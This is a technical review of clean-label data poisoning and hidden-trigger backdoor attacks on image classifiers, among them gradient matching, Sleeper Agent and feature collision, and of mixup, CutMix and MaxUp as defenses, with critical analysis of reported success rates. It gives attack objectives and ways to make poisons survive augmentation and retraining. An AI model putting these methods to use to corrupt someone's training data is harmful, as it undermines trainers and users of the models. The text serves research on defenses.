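The number of adjustments also limits how many augmented versions of an image the poisoner can try. If the poisoner drew from the 162 versions that the standard CIFAR-10 augmentation allows, 250 draws would cover about 127 of them on average, and 50 draws about 43. Geiping and colleagues found that a run of 50 adjustments succeeded in 40% of attempts, less than half the rate of the full run. A shorter run also leaves less time to improve the alignment, so reduced coverage can't be the only reason for the lower success rate.

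### The descent proposition

Geiping and colleagues also prove a result about when aligned gradients lower the loss on the mislabeled target. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta)$ be that loss and $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ the trainer's loss on the entire training set. The trainer uses plain gradient descent with step size $\alpha_k$:

$$\theta^{k+1} = \theta^k - \alpha_k \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta^k)$$

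The proof assumes that $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ has a lower limit and is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $K$ times the distance that the parameters move. If $\gamma_k$ is the angle between the two losses' gradients at step $k$, smoothness gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta^{k+1}) \le \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta^k) - \alpha_k \|\nabla \mathcal{L}\| \, \|\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\| \cos \gamma_k + \alpha_k^2 K \|\nabla \mathcal{L}\|^2$$

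The middle term is the poisoner's gain from a step in a partly favorable direction. The last term allows for the curvature of the loss, which can undo the gain if the step is too long. The loss on the mislabeled target is certain to fall if

$$\alpha_k K < \cos \gamma_k \; \frac{\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\|}{\|\nabla \mathcal{L}\|}$$

(Both the paper and Fowl's dissertation print the proposition with the ratio of lengths inverted. The form here follows from the proof.) Weak alignment makes this condition strict. If the cosine is 0.1 and the training gradient is ten times as long as the target's, $\alpha_k K$ must stay below 0.01.

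In the second half of the proposition, the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ shrinks to zero if the cosine stays above some fixed positive number from some step onward. Training then ends where no small change to the parameters would make the false label noticeably more likely. This doesn't prove that the attack succeeds, because the loss may level off before the model's prediction changes. The argument also requires that the step sizes not shrink too quickly, a condition the proposition omits. If they do, the parameters can settle at a point where the gradient is not zero.

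The strongest assumption is that the gradients stay aligned throughout training. The poisoner optimizes the alignment only at the final parameters of a trained surrogate, while the trainer's model starts from random parameters and passes through thousands of others. $\mathcal{B}$ also covers only the poisoned images, whereas the proposition concerns the gradient of the full training set, which is 99% clean in the CIFAR-10 experiments. Training on the clean images mostly counteracts the poison, because a model that learns to recognize otters becomes less likely to classify one as a Labrador.

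We have some reason to expect alignment to carry over to other parameters. If the poisoner could change pixels without limit, the best poison would be a copy of the target, which is aligned at every set of parameters. A perturbation of 16/255 is far too small to produce a copy, so Geiping and colleagues tested whether alignment persists. They trained one ResNet-18 on clean data and another on poisoned data, and recorded the average cosine in each pass. It was positive for both models early in training, but later turned negative for the clean model and stayed positive for the poisoned one. This is good evidence that the mechanism operates in practice, although an average over a pass can hide many individual steps in the wrong direction.

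Augmentation makes the assumption harder to satisfy, since the trainer computes gradients on shifted and mirrored copies of the poisons. A poison's gradient may align well when the image is in its stored position but not when it shifts by three pixels. Applying augmentation while crafting the poisons accounts for these changes, but still only at the surrogate's parameters.

### What the augmentation step adds

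Geiping and colleagues tested the augmentation step on CIFAR-10 using ResNet-18 networks, a bound of 16/255 and a budget of 1%. They drew ten cases at random, each with its own target, pair of classes and images to poison, and trained eight new models for each case.

| Surrogates | Poisoner augments | Trainer augments | Success rate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | 100% | 0 |
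| 1 | no | yes | 32.5% | 12.3 |
| 1 | yes | yes | 91.25% | 6.1 |
| 8 | no | no (as printed) | 78.75% | 11.8 |

Crops and flips prevent about two thirds of the attacks when the poisoner ignores them, but only about one in eleven when the poisoner includes them in the optimization. The comparison is stronger than the small number of cases suggests, because the experimenters used the same random seeds, and so the same cases, for both methods.

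In the published table, the row with eight surrogates lists no augmentation by either the poisoner or the trainer, yet eight surrogates did worse than one, which never failed under the same conditions. The caption also describes the augmentation step as a lower-compute replacement for an eight-model ensemble, a comparison that makes sense only if both faced the same trainer. The most likely explanation is a misprint. If the trainer did augment, the ensemble raised success from 32.5% to 78.75%, and a poisoner could recover much of the loss without simulating augmentation. Fowl's dissertation repeats both the figure and the claim about replacing the ensemble. The 78.75% is therefore weak evidence for either reading, but the other three rows don't depend on it.

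If every target were equally easy to attack, a success rate of 32.5% over 80 attempts would have a standard error of about 5 points. The actual standard error is 12 points, so the outcome must have depended heavily on the case. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) ran gradient matching against a larger sample of 100 airplane pictures from CIFAR-10 and also found that the attack was generally effective but that its success rate varied widely from picture to picture. The paper then estimates how hard an image is to poison, using a model trained only on clean data. An attacker who can choose among targets could do better than the average, while one who needs a particular image misclassified may do much worse.

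The poisoner and the trainer used the same kinds of transformation, but perhaps not the same distribution. In these experiments, the trainer used the standard crop and flip on CIFAR-10, and 224 × 224 crops with 28 pixels of padding and random flips on ImageNet. The poisoner also drew shifts, crops and flips, but the paper does not give their ranges. It mentions bilinear resampling to the original resolution, which would be unnecessary if the poisoner, like the trainer, only moved images by whole pixels.

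The stated threat model assumes that the poisoner doesn't know which augmentation the trainer uses. The poisoner guessed that the trainer would crop and flip, as nearly everyone does, and the guess was right. The 91.25% success rate therefore applies to a poisoner who correctly anticipates common practice. The table doesn't include a case where the poisoner prepares for augmentation and the trainer uses none, so the effect of preparing unnecessarily is unknown.

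All of this concerns a single target. When Geiping and colleagues used the same 500 poisoned images for several targets, the success rate per target fell to 65% for two targets and 36% for four. Each target has its own gradient, and the poisons can't match all of them equally well.

The attack barely changed the trainer's usual measurements. Accuracy on clean images was about 92% with or without the poisons, differing by around 0.1 points.

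### ImageNet and a commercial service

In the ImageNet experiments, the poisoner used a downloaded public network as the surrogate. Creating the poisons took less than four hours of GPU time, compared with an estimated 500 days for the older method with 24 surrogates. With a bound of 8/255 and a budget of 0.05%, the attack succeeded against eight of ten newly trained ResNet-18 models, one for each test case.

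All the poisons come from one class, and an average ImageNet class makes up only 0.1% of the data because there are 1,000 classes. With a budget of 0.05%, the poisoner therefore altered about half the pictures in the chosen class. Other experiments used a budget of 0.1%, which covers nearly all of them. On CIFAR-10, the 500 poisons are a tenth of their class. An attacker who posts pictures online and hopes that a trainer will collect them would find half a class much harder to supply than the overall percentage suggests.

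Geiping and colleagues also attacked four other architectures on ImageNet, including MobileNet-V2 and ResNet-50, and reported that the results extend to them. The smallest budget they tried was 0.01%. They report a success at that budget on a ResNet-18 in the paper's introduction, but the corresponding passage in Fowl's dissertation gives 0.1% and a ResNet-34. The result at 0.05% is safer to rely on.

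The trainer may not use everything the poisoner releases. Geiping and colleagues randomly removed half of the ImageNet training data, poisons included, and the attack succeeded in all five runs. When they removed 70%, it succeeded in three of five. They then repeated both tests with the surrogate trained on a random part of the data, so that the poisoner no longer knew the full training set. The attack succeeded in four of five runs with half the data removed and in three of five with 70% removed. Five runs are too few to establish a success rate, but they show that the attack can succeed without every poison reaching the trainer.

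The most realistic test used Cloud AutoML, a Google service that trained classifiers on a customer's images without revealing the model's design. Geiping and colleagues uploaded a poisoned version of ImageNet, with up to 950 images per class, and had the service train five models. The poisons came from a ResNet-18 surrogate, with a budget of 0.1% and a bound of 32/255, twice the largest bound in their other ImageNet experiments. All five models ranked "Labrador retriever" among their five most likely labels for the target, the otter, but only one ranked it first, which was the criterion for success in the CIFAR-10 experiments.

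The poisoner did not know the trainer's augmentation, architecture or training procedure, so the test can't show which of them weakened the attack. It also used only one target, and because targets vary so much in difficulty, another image might have produced five successes or none. The test shows that gradient matching can influence a model whose training is hidden from the poisoner, but it gives no useful estimate of how often.

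### Preparing for an unknown model

Some of the uncertainty about the trainer is unrelated to augmentation. Even between two ResNet-18 networks, the success rate at a bound of 8/255 is 45%, about half the 91.25% in the augmentation experiment, where the bound was 16/255. The smaller bound may not explain the whole difference, because the 45% comes from a separate benchmark with its own 100 fixed cases. Still, a poisoner who needs a less visible perturbation should expect a success rate below 91.25%.

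Adding surrogates of the same architecture helps poisons withstand the randomness of training, but it helps little against a model with a different architecture. With four ResNet-18 surrogates, success on ResNet-18 rose to 55%, but success on VGG11 stayed below 10% until the poisoner included VGG11 models among the surrogates.

Training more surrogates takes time. He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, propose to prepare for uncertain retraining with a single one. The trainer's model will not end up with the surrogate's parameters, so they search near the surrogate for the parameters at which the poison works worst, and optimize the poison for those:

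$$\min_{\Delta \in \mathcal{C}} \; \max_{\|v\|_2 \le \rho} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta^* + v)$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the parameters of a model trained on the poisoned data, and $v$ is a change to them of length at most $\rho$, which is 0.05 in all the experiments. "Sharpness" is how much a loss can rise within that distance. If a poison works only at a sharp, narrow minimum of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$, a slight difference between models will undo it. The inner maximization steers the poisoner toward a wider minimum.

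The method fits into gradient matching with one change. The poisoner first moves the frozen surrogate a short way in the direction that raises the loss on the mislabeled target fastest:

$$\hat{v} = \rho \, \frac{\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta)}{\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta)\|_2}$$

The program then computes the target's gradient at $\theta + \hat{v}$ instead of $\theta$, keeps the poisons' gradients at $\theta$, and maximizes the cosine as before. This adds very little computation and doesn't change the augmentation step, so a poisoner can use the two together.

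The augmentation step optimizes the average result over varied versions of the images, while the sharpness-aware objective optimizes the worst-case result over nearby model parameters. He and colleagues tested the sharpness-aware objective on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with budgets of 1% and 0.2% and bounds from 4/255 to 16/255, repeating each setting 50 times. They report that it makes gradient matching more effective and also helps when the trainer uses a different architecture.

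It is less clear why this should help so far from the surrogate. Two networks that start from different random parameters usually finish much further apart than 0.05, so the search almost certainly does not reach the trainer's model. Another architecture has different parameters, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation does not explicitly account for a change of architecture. The method relies on the hope that a poison which tolerates small changes near one model will also tolerate the larger differences between models. Their experiments support this, but the objective does not guarantee it.

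### Tests since 2020

The success rates in *Witches' Brew* come from small networks trained for 40 passes through the data with the augmentation that was standard in 2020. Researchers still use the attack to test defenses. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a way to clean poisoned training data using verified examples, tests its method against gradient matching on models trained from scratch. It uses 500 poisons on CIFAR-10 and 250 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, and tests a bound of 22/255 as well as the usual 8/255 and 16/255.

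Some later success rates are lower. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) trained 100 pairs of clean and poisoned models on CIFAR-10 to test a detection method, and gradient matching succeeded in 35% of the tests. Success depends strongly on the bound, the budget and the choice of targets, so this figure neither contradicts the 91.25% from 2020 nor shows that augmentation has become a better defense. Measuring how much the augmentation step helps the attack against a current training procedure would require running the attack with and without that step on the same targets, as Geiping and colleagues did.

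## Hidden-trigger backdoors that survive retraining

Gradient matching becomes less effective when the same poisons must work for several targets, but a backdoor should work on every image of a class, including images the poisoner has never seen. In a hidden-trigger backdoor, the model must also learn to respond to a patch that never appears in the training data.

### Colliding with a patched image

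Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, built such a backdoor by feature collision, for a trainer who downloads a finished network and retrains only its last layer. Suppose the poisoner wants the model to label dogs as cats when they carry the patch. The poisoner takes a picture of a dog, $s$, and pastes the patch $p$ onto it:

$$\tilde{s} = s \odot (1 - m) + p \odot m$$

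The mask $m$ is 1 where the patch goes and 0 elsewhere. The poisoner then starts from a picture of a cat, $t$, and looks for a slightly altered version $z$ that solves

$$\min_{z} \; \|f(z) - f(\tilde{s})\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z - t\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here $f$ gives the image's features, the values in the network's last hidden layer. The result still looks like a cat, but the network reacts to it as it does to the patched dog.

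The last layer computes its scores from the features alone, as $W f(x)$, where $W$ is a matrix of weights. If $f(z) = f(\tilde{s})$, the two images get the same scores for every $W$. So as long as $f$ stays fixed, training the last layer to label $z$ as a cat also trains it to label the patched dog as a cat.

Saha and colleagues tested the attack on ten random pairs of ImageNet classes, with a perturbation bound of 16/255. For each pair, they added 100 poisons to 800 clean images of one class and trained a two-way classifier. Accuracy on patched images from the other class was 43.7%, compared with 98.7% for a model trained without poisons. In another test, they matched features at an earlier layer and let the trainer retrain more of the network. The attack weakened as more of the network changed, with accuracy on patched images rising from 50.4% when the trainer retrained one layer to 64.6%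 when the trainer retrained three.

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, rebuilt the attack on CIFAR-10 and measured a success rate of 69% over 100 trials. When they added random crops and flips to the network's pre-training, the rate fell to 11%. The baseline already included data normalization and the same optimizer, so augmentation was the relevant change. Augmentation also raised the network's accuracy on clean test images from 77% to 84%. Better features may be harder to confuse, so the fall in success rate doesn't necessarily mean that crops and flips displaced the perturbations.

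Training from scratch defeats the attack almost completely. In the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, it succeeded in under 3% of attempts on average, with a bound of 8/255 and a 5 × 5 patch. Souri and colleagues doubled the bound and used an 8 × 8 patch, but the attack still succeeded in only 4% of attempts on average.

Borgnia and colleagues also tested the attack in *DP-InstaHide*. Its success rate fell from 60% to 20% with mixup and to 10% with CutMix. With 20 trials each, chance probably doesn't explain the fall, but it could explain the gap between mixup and CutMix. They ran the tests in Schwarzschild and colleagues' framework, where the attack never exceeded 10% in the standard benchmarks. The 60% starting rate is much closer to the 69% in the rebuilt version of the original experiment, so these results probably also describe a network with frozen features.

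The poisoner in these tests had not prepared for mixup or CutMix. Saha and colleagues average over random patch positions and random source images, but their objective only requires each poison to collide in its stored form, before the trainer blends or cuts it.

### Matching the gradient of a whole class

Sleeper Agent, the attack by Souri and colleagues, is designed for a trainer who starts from random parameters. It replaces feature collision with gradient matching. In the targeted attack, the poisons imitate the gradient of one mislabeled image. Here they imitate an average over $K$ patched training images from the source class:

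$$g_{\text{adv}} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(F(\tilde{x}_k, \theta),\, y_t\big)$$

where $\tilde{x}_k$ might be a dog with the patch and $y_t$ the label "cat". The poisoner alters pictures of real cats so that their combined gradient has the same direction as $g_{\text{adv}}$, using the same cosine objective as Geiping and colleagues. The patched dogs serve only to calculate the gradient and never enter the training set.

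This works for a whole class, even though gradient matching struggled with four separate targets, probably because the patched images have more in common. They belong to the same class, carry the same patch and need the same false label, so their gradients should share a common component, which the gradients of four unrelated targets may lack.

Souri and colleagues measured how much three other components contributed on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18 networks, a bound of 16/255 and a budget of 1%. The success rate is the share of patched test images from the source class that receive the false label.

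| Patch position | Poisons chosen by gradient length | Surrogate retrained | Success rate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed corner | no | no | 19.25% | 3.0 |
| Random | no | no | 33.95% | 4.6 |
| Random | no | yes | 59.42% | 5.8 |
| Random | yes | no | 63.49% | 6.1 |
| Random | yes | yes | 85.27% | 5.9 |

The full attack barely affected accuracy on clean images, which was 92.2%, compared with 92.3% for a model trained on clean data. Accuracy on unpatched images of the source class fell by less than one point.

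Like Geiping and colleagues, Souri and colleagues apply random crops and flips to the poisons during optimization. None of their experiments removes this step, so its contribution is unknown. It made a large difference to the targeted attack and may matter just as much here. But the objective is different, and they also retrain the surrogate, which could partly compensate for leaving out the crops and flips.

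### A trigger in random positions

Placing the patch at random is another use of expectation over transformation (EOT). Crops and flips during optimization prepare the poisons for what the trainer will do to them. Random placement instead prepares the model's reaction for the different ways in which the trigger may appear later. With a random mask $m$, the poisoner's objective becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x} \, \mathbb{E}_{m} \Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F(x \odot (1 - m) + p \odot m,\; \theta),\, y_t\big)\Big]$$

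where the averages run over source images and patch positions. An 8 × 8 patch fits into a 32 × 32 image in 25 × 25 = 625 positions. If the patch always sits in the bottom right corner, the poisons may reproduce a gradient that is partly specific to that corner and to the background that usually surrounds it. Averaging over positions favors what the patch contributes wherever it is.

Random placement raised the success rate from 19% to 34%, but the reason is uncertain because Souri and colleagues do not state where the patch was on the test images in each case. If the test images for the fixed-corner attack had patches elsewhere, the poisoner prepared for the wrong positions. If the test positions matched the poisoner's, random patches still had the advantage of sometimes covering part of the object. Saha and colleagues suggest that covering the object makes an attack easier, and they found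 that larger patches were much more effective.

### Choosing which images to alter

The poisoner can also choose which cats to alter. Souri and colleagues select the ones whose loss has the largest gradient on the surrogate. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the score of the correct class is $q - 1$, where $q$ is the probability the model gives that class. This is −0.01 for a cat that the model recognizes with 99% confidence and −0.40 for one it recognizes with 60% confidence. Other things being equal, the second image's gradient with respect to the parameters is about 40 times as large. An image that the model already classifies correctly with high confidence has little influence on training, and a small perturbation may not change that.

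Selection raised the success rate from 34% to 63% without retraining and from 59% to 85% with it. But the poisoner must be able to pick any 500 of the 5,000 cat images in the training set. A poisoner who controls only 500 has no choice of which to poison, so 59% is the more relevant figure.

Even 500 images may be hard for a poisoner to control. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted how many of the first 100 results came from the same source. The largest source supplied between 5 and 14 of them, depending on the class. A poisoner with a single website could therefore supply roughly a tenth of a class at best, and would have to alter nearly everything on the site.

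The attack also works with fewer images, though less often. With the full method, 250 poisons gave a success rate of 72%, 100 gave 50% and 50 gave 25%. Souri and colleagues also let the poisoner choose images from all ten classes instead of only cats, which means a trainer can't limit the search for poisons to one class. The success rate was then 42% when 1% of the training images were poisoned and 67% when 3% were.

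### Retraining the surrogate

Retraining keeps the surrogate closer to a model that trains on the poisons. Souri and colleagues alternate between the two sides of the two-level problem:

$$\theta_j = \text{Train}(\Delta_j), \qquad \Delta_{j+1} = \text{Optimize}(\Delta_j, \theta_j)$$

The first surrogate, $\theta_0$, is trained on clean data. Retraining the surrogate four times splits the 250 perturbation adjustments into five rounds of 50. The surrogate's parameters stay fixed within each round, so the adjustments are computed without accounting for how they would change the model in training.

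With two retrainings, the success rate rose from 63% to 71%. It reached 85% with four and 86% with eight, so four gave nearly all of the benefit. On CIFAR-10, each retraining takes 40 passes through the data, so four retrainings plus the initial training take 200 passes, compared with 40 for the basic attack.

With similar effort, a poisoner could instead train several surrogates from different random starts. Four surrogates without retraining gave a success rate of 75% (standard error 4 points), and one surrogate with four retrainings gave 85% (standard error 6 points). This is only weak evidence that retraining works better. Combining the two raised success only to 88% and took about four times as much training as one retrained surrogate.

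Souri and colleagues also measured how closely the poisons' gradients aligned with the poisoner's objective while new models trained on them. Alignment was far better for the full attack than for the version without selection and retraining. This supports the proposed mechanism, but the comparison removed both components at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from retraining.

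He and colleagues also apply their sharpness-aware objective to backdoor attacks, as another way to help the poison work on models that differ from the original surrogate.

The poisoner can also anticipate augmentation by applying the trainer's likely transformations each time the surrogate is retrained. The surrogate then reflects the combined effect of augmentation and the poisons. This works even for transformations that are hard to differentiate, because ordinary training doesn't pass gradients back to the stored pixels.

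### Mixup and adversarial training

Souri and colleagues tested their attack against several defenses on CIFAR-10:

| Defense | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.27% | 92.31% |
| Mixup | 69.75% | 91.32% |
| Adversarial training, radius 4/255 | 52.83% | 88.63% |
| Spectral signatures | 37.17% | 89.94% |
| Activation clustering | 15.17% | 72.38% |

Spectral signatures and activation clustering are filters that look for training images with unusual features in a trained model. The trainer removes the images they flag and retrains the model.

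The result for mixup is imprecise. The attack's average success rate is 69.75% with a standard error of 10.77 points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 48% to 91%. Mixup might remove nearly half of the attack's success or have no effect. Because a success rate must lie between 0 and 100%, a standard error this large is possible at that average only with fewer than 20 runs.

Souri and colleagues list only flips and crops as augmentations for both datasets, apart from the usual resizing on ImageNet. They do not mention mixup in the surrogate's training or in the optimization of the poisons. The test was therefore most likely non-adaptive, meaning that the poisoner who achieved the 69.75% success rate had not prepared for mixup. Preparing for mixup made targeted poisoning more successful in tests by Borgnia and colleagues, but Souri and colleagues' experiment does not show whether the same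 would happen here.

Even so, mixup weakened this attack far less than it weakened the one by Saha and colleagues, which fell from 60% to 20%, though differences in setup make the numbers hard to compare. One plausible explanation is that feature collision requires an individual poison to land at a precise point in feature space, and blending moves it away. Gradient matching relies on the direction of a sum over 500 images, so errors in individual poisons can partly cancel. Souri and colleagues did not test CutMix, which was at least as effective as mixup against the older attack.

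*Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025), a defense for training with few labeled images, reports that mixup leaves the trigger pattern in poisoned images intact. This is another reason not to rely on mixup. The defense uses it only to recover lost accuracy, after two other components have reduced attack success from 90% to 1%. The finding about mixup concerns triggers present in the training images. A hidden-trigger poison contains a perturbation instead of the trigger, but mixup leaves all of that in place too.

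Adversarial training was more effective, though more than half of the patched images still received the false label. The trainer's perturbations were limited to a quarter of the size allowed to the poisoner. A higher limit might stop more attacks, but accuracy on clean images had already fallen by almost four points. Souri and colleagues do not describe any attempt to prepare the poisons for adversarial training or mixup.

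The two filters did better than mixup, so augmentation was not the strongest simple defense in this comparison. Spectral signatures more than halved the success rate while lowering accuracy by 2.4 points. Activation clustering stopped most attacks but reduced accuracy by 20 points. *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (2021), which proposes another way to separate poisoned from clean data, also reports success against Sleeper Agent, using both its own training procedure and that of Souri and colleagues.

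### ImageNet, other architectures and class pairs

The attack is less reliable on ImageNet. With a budget of 0.05%, a bound of 16/255 and two retrainings, it succeeded on 44% of patched images for ResNet-18 and 41% for MobileNetV2. Halving the number of poisons reduced success on ResNet-18 to 27%, and halving the bound instead reduced it to 28%. These rates are far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes.

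Transfer to another architecture is a problem even on CIFAR-10. Poisons crafted on a single ResNet-18 with retraining succeeded on 29% of patched images for MobileNet-V2 and 32% for VGG11. Poisons crafted on a VGG11 reached 57% on ResNet-18, so the choice of surrogate matters. Retraining adapts the poisons to how one architecture reacts to them. Souri and colleagues give no figures for a single ResNet-18 without retraining in this test, so it is unclear how much of that benefit carries over to another architecture.

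Using several surrogates with different architectures helped considerably. The average success rate was 54% when the mixture left out the trainer's architecture and 73% when it included it. The poisoner did not retrain these surrogates, because retraining several models takes a lot of compute.

Averages also hide how much the outcome depends on the two classes. Souri and colleagues report that the share of patched images that receive the false label ranges from few to nearly all. In most trials of the full attack on CIFAR-10, the share was above 95%, so the average of 85% must include some serious failures. In a closely related experiment with randomly generated patches, they averaged over 24 runs and found a standard error of 5.8 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 28 points between runs.

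Large objects may partly explain why the attack works less well on some class pairs, since a big object can dominate the image even when the patch is present. A poisoner who is free to choose the classes can test several pairs on a surrogate model and keep the best, but the average success rate is a poor guide to the chances of a poisoner who needs one specific pair.

### Later clean-label backdoors

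Later attacks need less information and fewer poisons. *Narcissus* (2022) requires only examples from the poisoner's target class and alters at most 0.05% of the training data. It reports success rates at least 30 times as high as those of earlier clean-label backdoors that used the entire training set. None of the defenses in its tests fully prevented or removed the backdoor.

*Checkerboard* (2026) uses no surrogate. Neighboring pixels in natural photographs usually have similar values, so a pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next is easy to distinguish. The paper derives a checkerboard as the best trigger under a simple mathematical model of this smoothness. On CIFAR-10, 20 poisoned images with a trigger strength of 10/255 gave a success rate of 95.72%. Sleeper Agent reached 56% with 500 images at the same bound, but its task was harder because it keeps the trigger out of the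 training data.

Shifting a checkerboard by one pixel makes every bright square dark and every dark square bright. Exactly half of the 162 versions that standard CIFAR-10 crops and flips can produce reverse the pattern this way. For a linear model the effects would cancel, as in the example with two pixels and weights (1, −1), but a convolutional network can learn to detect the alternation itself, whichever squares are bright. The pattern also repeats across the image, so a piece that survives CutMix still contains it. This makes a checkerboard a promising candidate for surviving both kinds of augmentation without any optimization, but the 95.72% figure does not isolate the effect of either. *Checkerboard* reports that the attack remains effective against current backdoor defenses and, with a simple modification, resists defenses adapted to it.

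Some trainers now enlarge their data with images from a generative model. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) found that existing clean-label backdoors became much less effective when applied directly to such images. It introduces InvLBA, an attack designed for generated data, and reports higher success rates than earlier methods and strong resistance to defenses. Designing the attack for the trainer's augmentation again restores its effectiveness, although this augmentation adds new images rather than randomly transforming each poison during training.

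## Mixup, CutMix and MaxUp against an adaptive poisoner

Random crops and flips leave most of a perturbation intact, and *Witches' Brew* showed that a poisoner can optimize through them. Mixup, CutMix and MaxUp change the training images far more. Borgnia and colleagues tested these augmentations against gradient matching, both with a poisoner who had prepared only for crops and flips and with one who knew which augmentation the trainer would use.

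### The experiment

The trainer used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and the poisoner could change 1% of the images by up to 16/255. For each run, Borgnia and colleagues drew a random target image and a random wrong label, created the poisons, trained a new model from scratch and checked how it labeled the target. They report averages over 20 runs. They trained all the models with random crops and flips, including those without any further defense.

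| Trainer's defense | Non-adaptive attack | Adaptive attack | 95% interval for the adaptive rate | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 70–97% | 92.08% |
| Two-way mixup | 45% | 72% | 50–87% | 91.50% |
| Four-way mixup | 5% | 55% | 34–74% | 87.45% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 39–78% | 91.62% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81.25% | 60–93% | 91.64% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 8–42% | 86.05% |
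| Gradient noise, level 0.01 | 77% | 86% | 65–95% | 91.33% |
| Gradient noise, level 0.05 | 1% | 40% | 22–61% | 81.62% |

In the last two rows, the trainer limits the length of the training gradients and adds random noise to them, a technique borrowed from differential privacy. The intervals are not from the paper; the next subsection explains the calculation.

When the poisoner prepared for these defenses, the attack succeeded in 20% of runs against MaxUp and 55% against four-way mixup. The non-adaptive test did not show this difference, because the attack succeeded in only 5% of runs against each.

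Two-way mixup, CutMix and cutout each reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point, but the adaptive attack still succeeded in 60% to 81% of runs against them. Four-way mixup reduced accuracy by 4.6 points, and MaxUp reduced it by 6.0, raising the model's error rate from 7.9% to 14.0%. Borgnia and colleagues' conclusion that the augmentations barely reduce accuracy is therefore true only of the first three. Strong gradient noise reduced accuracy even more than MaxUp did, and the adaptive attack succeeded more often against it.

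The short training schedule may make the augmentations look worse than they are. These models trained for 40 passes through the data, and CutMix slightly lowered their accuracy. When Borgnia and colleagues trained for 80 passes on data in which a tenth of one class carried a visible backdoor patch, CutMix raised accuracy from 94.3% to 95.1%. A longer schedule might also change how often gradient matching succeeds.

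The same tests show that the best augmentation depends on the attack. When every image in a class carried a visible patch, CutMix reduced the attack's success rate from 98.3% to 14.1%, while with mixup it was 99.8%. But in the non-adaptive test with gradient matching, CutMix was the least effective of the five augmentations. Cutting an image can remove a patch completely, but it usually leaves part of a perturbation that covers the whole image.

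Mixup and CutMix also worked much better against Poison Frogs than against Convex Polytope, two attacks on networks with frozen features. Each augmentation reduced the success rate of Poison Frogs, a feature-collision attack, from 80% to 5%. Convex Polytope succeeded in 95% of runs without a defense, 70% with mixup and 50% with CutMix. It surrounds the target with poisons, so moving any single poison should affect it less. On ImageNet, two-way mixup reduced the success rate of gradient matching from 90% to 50% and four-way mixup reduced it to 30%, over ten trials each. Borgnia and colleagues report no adaptive rates for these attacks or for ImageNet, so the results do not show how well the augmentations would work against a poisoner who expected them.

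### How precise the rates are

With $n$ independent runs and an observed success rate $\hat p$, Wilson's formula gives an approximate 95% interval for the true rate:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

The intervals in the table assume 20 independent runs. MaxUp's 4 successes give a range of 8% to 42%, and four-way mixup's 11 successes give 34% to 74%.

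Some of the published rates cannot come from 20 equally weighted runs, which would always produce a multiple of 5%. The extended paper gives adaptive rates of 72.73% for two-way mixup and 81.25% for cutout, and a non-adaptive rate of 5.26% for MaxUp. The smallest samples that fit are 8 successes out of 11, 13 out of 16 and 1 out of 19, so some runs may be missing. If the mixup rate does come from 11 runs, its interval widens to 43–90%.

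The rates for gradient noise appear to come from a larger sample. The extended paper gives 86.25% for the adaptive attack on the weaker noise, which equals 69 out of 80. The rates of 77% and 1% would match 62 and 1 out of 80 if rounded down, as apparently happened when 72.73% became 72%. The 80 runs in *Witches' Brew* consisted of eight models for each of ten targets. The same design would explain the gradient noise rates, but neither paper confirms it.

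Among single augmentations, adapting the attack clearly helped only against four-way mixup, where successes rose from 1 to 11 out of 20. The increases for two-way mixup, cutout and MaxUp could each be due to chance. It is also unclear whether two-way mixup or cutout protects against an adaptive poisoner, because the attack's success rates against them are too close to the 90% it reaches without a defense. MaxUp's protection is much too large to be due to chance.

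Small samples are common in this field because each run involves training at least one new model. Fowl and Geiping, who wrote the *data poisoning* software for these attacks, describe 10 to 20 test cases as "probably the absolute minimum" in its instructions. They also recommend training several models on the same poisons, since the success of weaker attacks can vary between training runs.

### What the poisoner adapted

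Borgnia and colleagues adapted the attack by training the surrogate with the trainer's augmentation. They do not say in either version of their paper that they also blended or cut the poisoned images during the optimization. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) use the same approach for CutMix and MaxUp in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*.

This accounts for only part of the augmentation's effect, because the trainer computes gradients on blends of the poisons with other images. A perturbation may produce the right gradient in the stored image but a different one when that image is blended equally with a picture of a ship.

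A more complete attack would include the blending in the gradient of each poison. For two-way mixup, this gradient becomes

$$\tilde g_i = \mathbb{E}_{j,\lambda}\Big[\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(F(\lambda(x_i + \Delta_i) + (1-\lambda)x_j,\, \theta),\; \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda) y_j\big)\Big]$$

At each step, the poisoner would draw a new partner image $x_j$ and a new ratio $\lambda$, and align the sum of the mixed images' gradients with the target's gradient. This is expectation over transformation (EOT) applied to mixup.

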